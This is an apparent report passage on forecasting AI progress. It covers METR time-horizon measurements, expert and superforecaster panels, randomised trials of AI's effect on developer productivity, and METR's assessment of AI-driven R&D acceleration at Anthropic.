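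By the time METR measured Mythos Preview, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to distinguish the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR now labels any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The uncertainty was already large in February, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

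*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares that result with a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January. Cotra had expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative".

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

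If that week is a 50% horizon, the figure METR usually reports first, the 80% horizon is much shorter. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). At the same ratio, a 40-hour week would become about seven hours at 80% success, close to the eight hours that the median expert had expected in 2030.

Two reanalyses affect how much weight such figures deserve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,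 found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the trend to predict when coding will be fully automated have to assume that such irregularities won't recur for longer tasks.

Models remained weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A forecaster who was much too cautious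 about time horizons could therefore still be right that automating a software engineer's whole job will take longer.

### General AI, and a question the institute misreported

Wave 8 also covered general AI. The institute defined it as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave even odds that it would happen by 2047.

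The condition makes these dates earlier than they would otherwise be. The median expert put the conditional probability of general AI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who shared the median expert's views exactly would give general AI an even chance overall only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), sometime between 2050 and 2065. The panel's date falls between the two from Grace's 2023 survey, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

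The institute made a mistake with an earlier question on the same subject. In wave 1 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, it can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

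The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The same answer could therefore reflect different beliefs about the future. One panellist might answer 23% for rapid progress because they believe it has a 23% chance and that everyone would recognise it. Another might give the same answer while certain that progress will be moderate, because they expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid.

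After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The wave 8 question also depends on the panel's opinion, but respondents give the probability that a majority will agree, so this error doesn't arise.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress, and that the list had no option for someone who expected less. One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The answers can therefore be used to compare groups, but a vote for slow progress is not a prediction that AI will do half of those freelance jobs.

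### A pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the institute asked a small group how likely it was that AI would speed up its own development. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the methods. A developer who doubles the computing power and halves the amount needed for the same result increases effective compute fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed, so that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

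Eight experts gave a median forecast of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI was already better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would soon be able to do such projects, and much less about what would follow if it could.

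The experts and superforecasters still disagreed much more about the consequences for society. The institute asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. They still disagreed when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times faster.

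METR recruited these "experts" by inviting people with experience of either technical AI research or forecasting AI progress, not by sampling AI researchers. One of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine-learning research. People who spend their time forecasting AI probably chose to because they expect AI to matter, so the selection effect could be stronger here than in the panel. With only eight people, inviting one or two different people could also have changed the median.

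Part of what the pilot asked about may already be happening. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. The estimate covers one company over about a year and doesn't measure effective compute, so it cannot settle the pilot's question.

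### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked forecasts made before LEAP. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament about threats to humanity, which included questions on AI progress. It published the first results in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

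Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that later occurred, while AI experts had given 24.6%. Counting only outcomes that occurred favours anyone who gives high odds to everything, but it is still clear that the group with the closer connection to AI was less wrong.

This is evidence against the theory that experts exaggerate because they benefit from excitement about AI. If that theory were right, the experts' forecasts should have been too high, and the superforecasters, who had less to gain, should have been more accurate. The experts' greater optimism seems to come at least partly from knowledge.

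The result doesn't rule out an effect of interest, because enthusiasm can raise a forecast that would otherwise have been even further below the true result. Suppose an expert's unbiased reading of the evidence implies a benchmark score of 40%, enthusiasm raises the forecast to 50%, and the true result is 70%. The forecast is inflated but still too low. An enthusiast who knew no more than the superforecasters would also have beaten them in these years, because progress was fast. A period in which AI disappointed most people would separate knowledge from enthusiasm much better, since experts who knew more should then have lowered their forecasts before others did.

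Forecasters do not always underestimate benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for that year was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many had thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. The second mistake had little to do with how capable they thought AI was.

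LEAP has begun to show how experts and superforecasters change their minds. In 2025 and again in wave 8, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity ranks at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by more than half in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more. The superforecasters may have been responding to advances in AI that had surprised both groups, but the institute also shows panellists one another's forecasts, so some may have deferred to the experts.

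## A randomised trial of developers who expected AI to speed them up

Forecasters underestimated AI on most of the tests described above, but they overestimated how much it would help experienced developers with their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Developers, economists and machine-learning experts all predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but the developers took longer when they could use it.

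### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The participants were 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to split tasks longer than two hours into smaller ones.

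For every task, the developers forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then decided at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI for that task. In 136 tasks the developer could use any AI tool, or none, and in the other 110 they had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

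The coin toss kept developers from choosing AI for the tasks that suit it best, which could have made it look more helpful than it is. The developers also defined the tasks beforehand, which helped avoid a problem in earlier field experiments. Those had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both numbers by making code wordier or splitting work into smaller pieces, without anyone getting more done.

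The developers logged their working time, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Judging by their own forecasts, the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, so a plain comparison of averages made AI look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting an equation:

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI, and *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affects the time. For a given forecast, access to AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. The estimate of e^β was 1.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with access to AI. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate, which METR (2026) gave when reporting a later trial, runs from 2% to 39% longer.

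| | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| 34 economists | 39% less | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

### One task from forecast to result

One task came from stdlib, a collection of ready-made code for the programming language JavaScript. A function that splits text into sentences was treating every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the repair to take an hour by hand and 45 minutes with AI, a 25% saving, close to the group's average forecast. The coin toss assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes, just over half the time they had expected to need with AI.

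This doesn't show that AI would have slowed the repair. AI might have cut the time to fifteen minutes, but the developer can't find out by repeating the repair, because they already know the fix. METR could estimate AI's effect only by comparing many tasks, and developers have no such comparison in their daily work.

By the trial's averages, a developer with a task that needs 60 minutes by hand expects to finish it in 46 minutes with AI and actually takes 71. If the developer still believes that AI cut the time by a fifth, that implies the task would have taken 89 minutes by hand (71 ÷ 0.8) instead of 60. The developers gave one estimate for all their tasks together, so this example illustrates their average answer rather than a mistake anyone made about a single task.

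The developers knew roughly how long they had worked with AI but misjudged how long they would have needed without it. For the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' logs and 25% based on the length of the recordings, so careless timekeeping does not seem to explain the mistake.

### Why experience did not correct them

The developers did not notice that AI was slowing them down, even though nearly all had used language models before, typically for tens to hundreds of hours, and each completed about fifteen tasks during the trial. Their average estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20%, still 39 percentage points from the measured effect. The economists and machine-learning experts, who did not do the tasks, were even further off, so experience may have helped the developers a little.

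The developers were much better at judging how long each task would take and which tasks suited AI. Their time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was largest where they expected the least help.

Enthusiasm for AI could explain why developers judged individual tasks well but were too optimistic overall. A developer who expects AI to help may remember the times it did. One participant thought it had saved three hours on a job involving an unfamiliar tool. Another spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the code and solved it by hand. But Becker and colleagues did not measure enthusiasm separately, and developers who had simply picked up a mistaken belief from co-workers or the press would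 have given the same answers.

Over-optimism may also have caused part of the slowdown. Participants could always ignore the AI, so a developer who knew it was slowing them down would have worked by hand and lost almost no time. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues analysed, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Becker and colleagues also attribute the slowdown to the developers' close knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, and unwritten rules that were unavailable to the AI.

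The overestimate is more certain than the slowdown. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the favourable end of the interval, the developers' later estimate would be 22 points too optimistic. The trial had only 16 participants, all working on code they knew well, so we can't infer from it how AI affected most programmers in 2025. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up people working on new projects or unfamiliar code.

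Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, so lack of practice could reasonably explain the slowdown, but those who had used it were slowed about as much as the rest. The one developer listed as having more than 50 hours of practice worked roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had started with more than 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks reduced the estimated gain for experienced users to about zero.

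### Why money is a poor explanation

METR paid the developers $150 an hour regardless of whether they used AI or what the trial found. They were working on their own projects and weren't selling their opinions about AI. Some may have owned shares in AI companies, and a few of the projects, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, are AI software. But a developer worried about losing work to AI had a reason to underestimate it, and the group overestimated how much it would help them.

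The experts' forecasts are also evidence against a financial explanation. The machine-learning group included people working at leading AI companies, while the economists were mostly academics and doctoral students, yet the two groups' average forecasts were only one percentage point apart. Industry experts and economists on the LEAP panel had also differed little.

METR also paid the experts small sums for accuracy, so the payments gave them no reason to exaggerate. Most could earn $50 multiplied by one minus the square of the gap between the uplift they guessed and the true uplift. An expert who predicted a 38% time saving was guessing an uplift of 1.61x. The true uplift was 0.84x, so that expert would have earned $50 × (1 − 0.77²), or about $20.

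The experts also had published evidence to support their optimism. Earlier experiments had reported that AI made programmers 21% or even 56% faster. The participants did artificial tasks, such as writing a very simple web server, rather than working on large existing projects. An economist who assumed that the results would carry over to such projects made an ordinary error of generalisation, so the experts' forecasts are weaker evidence of enthusiasm than the developers' own estimates.

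METR itself has a stake in the subject, though its obvious stake is not financial. It told recruits that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, which it thinks is important to prepare for. The finding that AI slowed programmers down made that speed-up look further away, so it did not help METR's case for preparing.

If money doesn't explain why the developers felt faster, the ease of working with AI might. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and one hadn't really thought about some of the problems. People can easily assume that work went faster because it felt easier. However, another developer noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues class this evidence as mixed. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it, even if it wasn't speed.

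Developers may also leave waiting time out of their impressions of their speed, even when they log it. One participant looked at Twitter while the AI worked. But waiting took only about 4% of the time on tasks that allowed AI, or three minutes of the 71 in the example above, which is far too little to explain why someone would think a 60-minute job takes 89. Checking and tidying the AI's output took another 9%, or about six minutes. Developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, so anyone who judged their speed by those activities would have felt faster than they were.

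### When enthusiasts avoid the trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the original trial.

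The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI had no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the trial indicated.

This is because the keenest AI users had begun to avoid the trial. During 2025 many programmers adopted AI agents, which can carry out a task with little supervision, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI. After the original trial, one participant had already told METR that they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

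Those who did join could hold back tasks, and when METR surveyed them, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine and a half hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of only 5%. That figure is correct for the eight tasks in the trial but far below the saving across all ten.

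In the 2025 trial, developers' enthusiasm for AI led them to overestimate how much it helped, but random assignment largely kept this bias out of the measured effect. In the follow-up, enthusiasm affected which developers and tasks entered the trial, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR therefore treats the follow-up's estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit.

Whether these estimates are too low depends on the developers being right about which tasks AI makes much faster. In the original trial they misjudged AI's overall effect, but they could tell which tasks suited it better than others. So it is reasonable to think the missing tasks would have shown larger savings, though perhaps not a cut from twenty hours to two.

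Nobody knows how large the correction for selection should be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, makes a rough calculation that gives the missing work as much weight as the observed work and uses assumptions chosen to favour AI. The resulting speedup of about 20% is best read as a test of how much selection could matter, not as an estimate of the true speedup.

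Other problems make the follow-up harder to interpret. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on an unrelated job while an agent was running and found it hard to say how much time each job had taken. Others wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always comparable.

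### What later measurements add

The 19% slowdown in 2025 was measured with models that AI companies have since replaced several times, and even the follow-up used tools that are now about a year old. The figure is therefore not evidence that AI slows programmers down today. The evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own speed has lasted better because it doesn't depend on a particular model, although the size of the error may well have changed.

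METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of the selection problem. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

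In this design, participants can't hold back tasks, and nobody has to give up AI. But this means the pilot compares two AI models and can't show how much faster people work with either one than by hand. It also covers a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work at which AI has progressed fastest.

Company records cover far more work, though without random assignment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both the simpler assistants and the newer agents increased coding productivity, but the companies' software output did not rise in proportion. With agents, code review took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A programmer at such a company could correctly believe that they write code much faster and still overestimate how much sooner the software will be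 ready.

Studies of AI and programming also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 indicators of productivity or related things in the research they reviewed, but individual studies typically used only five. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's introduction of such tools, reports that surveys of developers are the most common source of evidence. The gap between felt and measured speed therefore affects much of what people believe about AI's usefulness.

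Programmers now report much larger gains than those in the 2025 trial did. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable AI made their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question.

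Answers about speed and answers about value can differ and both be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends an hour having AI build an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. AI made that task ten times faster, but if the chart is worth no more than an hour of the researcher's usual work, using AI added no value. METR therefore expects questions about speed to overstate the benefit.

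Some respondents probably exaggerated the value too. Seven reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of METR's questions about value. METR could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the improvement. The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used the coding agent Claude Code.

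Subtracting the 2025 trial's error from such answers would be a mistake. The trial involved 16 developers using much weaker tools, and METR knows of no other study that has compared the same people's estimates with experimental results on the same measure. A threefold gain in speed could be roughly right for some kinds of work in 2026, but we can't tell which from the survey because it didn't measure how long the work took.

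METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed. They knew about the earlier error, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made them more realistic. But it may have made them too cautious, or their work may benefit less from AI. They also had a small stake of their own, since their employer had become known for showing that programmers overestimate AI.

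## AI company staff on the automation of their own research

Staff at AI companies can see more of AI's effect on AI research than most of the people METR has surveyed. They use new models before the public can, and they remember how long an experiment took before AI could help. Many own shares in their employer, or joined it because they expected fast progress. Anthropic has repeatedly asked some of its staff how much faster AI makes them, and has used staff answers to argue that its models are safe.

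### Eight researchers in 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) records what eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities expected before AI agents were much use to them. Owen asked them open-ended questions on behalf of Epoch AI. They described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and interpreting the result. They said that deciding what to test was vital but took relatively little time, while writing and debugging code took much more, even for those senior enough to plan and manage other people's research.

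The eight then predicted how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. Two of them expected agents that could take a plain-language description of an experiment, write the code and run the experiment. Judging by how these two divided their time, such agents could do at least half of their work.

Two others expected coding assistants to improve without making much difference to research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The remaining four made forecasts between these extremes. All eight agreed that AI would speed up research mainly by taking over the engineering, but their forecasts differed because they disagreed about when AI would be good enough to do that work.

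Owen also showed them two tests then in development. In one, an AI system had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model briefly and measure the result. In the other, it had to find a fault in machine-learning code. Six of the eight thought that a system able to pass such tests would automate a significant part of AI research, but six also doubted that one would exist soon. People who do this work disagreed about how much of their job it takes up. One said that a system able to do the first kind of task would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

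The two optimists seem to have been closest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals. The optimists had expected roughly this by 2029. However, Anthropic is describing its own product, and two correct guesses among eight are little evidence that optimists know more. Most participants had stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

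### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic has published staff estimates of uplift for several models. The first three figures below come from surveys, and the last comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji.

| Model | Who answered | Self-reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Mean 2.5x, from 1.3x to 8x |
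| Claude Mythos | Staff | About 4x |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff voting on Slack | Average about 12x |

Different people answered each time, so the table doesn't show a sixfold rise in under a year. The heavy users asked about Opus 4.5 had presumably become heavy users because AI suited their work. With so few answers, one high estimate can also raise the average a lot. If only one person gave the 8x answer for Opus 4.6, the other fifteen averaged about 2.2x.

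Outsiders doubted the figures from the start. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum user suspected that the Opus 4.5 answers were inflated, and cited the 2025 trial in which developers misjudged their own speed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, disputes the later figure. It suggests that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully would put the true gain nearer 1.5x than 4x.

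Part of this dispute is about what "faster" means. Redwood's measure is serial labour acceleration, the gain from having every employee do everything faster, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Someone who answers a survey in a few minutes may well be thinking only of faster coding.

Records of code don't rely on memory, but interpreting them requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had raised researchers' uplift above 2x. The result depends on a line of code being as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

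### A survey as evidence of safety

Anthropic has also used staff opinion as evidence of its models' limits. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed that section and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the survey's size, Anthropic's framing of it, and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing reply to one question as a "no". METR had found in its own research that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

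The survey's small size matters more than the miscounted reply. Suppose a company chooses 16 employees at random and all of them say that a model cannot replace a researcher. Up to about 17% of the whole staff could still think that it can, because a sample of 16 would include nobody from a minority of that size about one time in twenty. If one of the 16 didn't answer, the limit rises to about 18%. At a company with a thousand researchers, well over a hundred could disagree, and they could be the people who use the model most skilfully.

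METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, when AI that only speeds research up a great deal could also be dangerous. Staff can truthfully report both that a model makes them 2.5 times faster and that it can't replace anybody. The second answer is reassuring only if AI has to be able to replace researchers before it becomes dangerous.

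Enthusiasm is a poor explanation for the staff's "no" answers, because enthusiasts would be inclined to say that the model can do the job. But staff were also judging whether a machine could do work like their own, and pride would incline them to answer "no". They may also have realised that a "yes" would cause difficulties for their employer. The survey provides no way to separate these influences from a sincere and correct judgement.

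METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report, but by the time of the review it had done its own evaluation of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how much Anthropic's case depended on material the public couldn't see, including its internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

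### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI. It reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees did the work. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

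Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so that progress can be measured even after a model has mastered the easier tests. Anthropic's version follows Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

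The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It does not reflect uncertainty about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which METR had to assume. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

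When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case much of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Unreleased models pushed the estimate the other way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's earlier published figure of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one.) Someone who saw only released models could reasonably have taken the increase for a single jump. The internal models made a lasting change of pace more plausible, so insiders had better evidence than the public on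 this point.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

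All these figures concern well-specified tasks whose results a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also understood that, without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

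Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

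METR is not disinterested either. It depends on companies for access, and Bot Mutiny notes METR's admission that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic also withdrew one planned check, on how it divides its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion.

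### Twelve times faster, for twice the progress

Staff said in October that AI made them about twelve times faster, yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are consistent. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

In the first of her argument's three steps, she assumes that growing computing power and better methods have each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

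In the second step, better methods come from researchers' labour and the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes a common economic formula that weights the two equally: the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly four to nine times the labour.

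In the third, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra ends with a rough estimate that staff would now need an uplift of about 10x, close to the 12x they reported.

The first two steps can also turn the earlier surveys into forecasts of progress. If staff work *u* times faster, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (√*u* + 1)/2. The 2.5x that staff reported for Opus 4.6 would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, 4x would make it 1.5 times as fast, and 12x about 2.2 times. Inflated self-reports therefore inflate the forecast of progress by a smaller proportion. If the true uplift in October was 6x, half what staff reported, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast.

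The match between 10x and 12x is weaker evidence than it appears, because the result is very sensitive to the second step. Tripling the rate would take an uplift of about five if labour counted for 70% of discovery and experiments for 30%, but nearly forty if those shares were reversed. Nobody has measured the shares well. METR itself treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence, and because people voted publicly with emoji, they could see what their colleagues chose.

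Much of the individual gain may be going into reading what AI agents write, according to other company data. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents people use interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, but the amount they can read now limits how much they get from agents. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

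Anthropic had also begun to hire a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its managers increasingly looked for judgement and independence over technical expertise. These changes fit its claim that AI is transforming its research, which would be hard to believe if its hiring had stayed the same. But Anthropic also has other reasons to change its recruitment as it grows.

### A threshold at a factor of two

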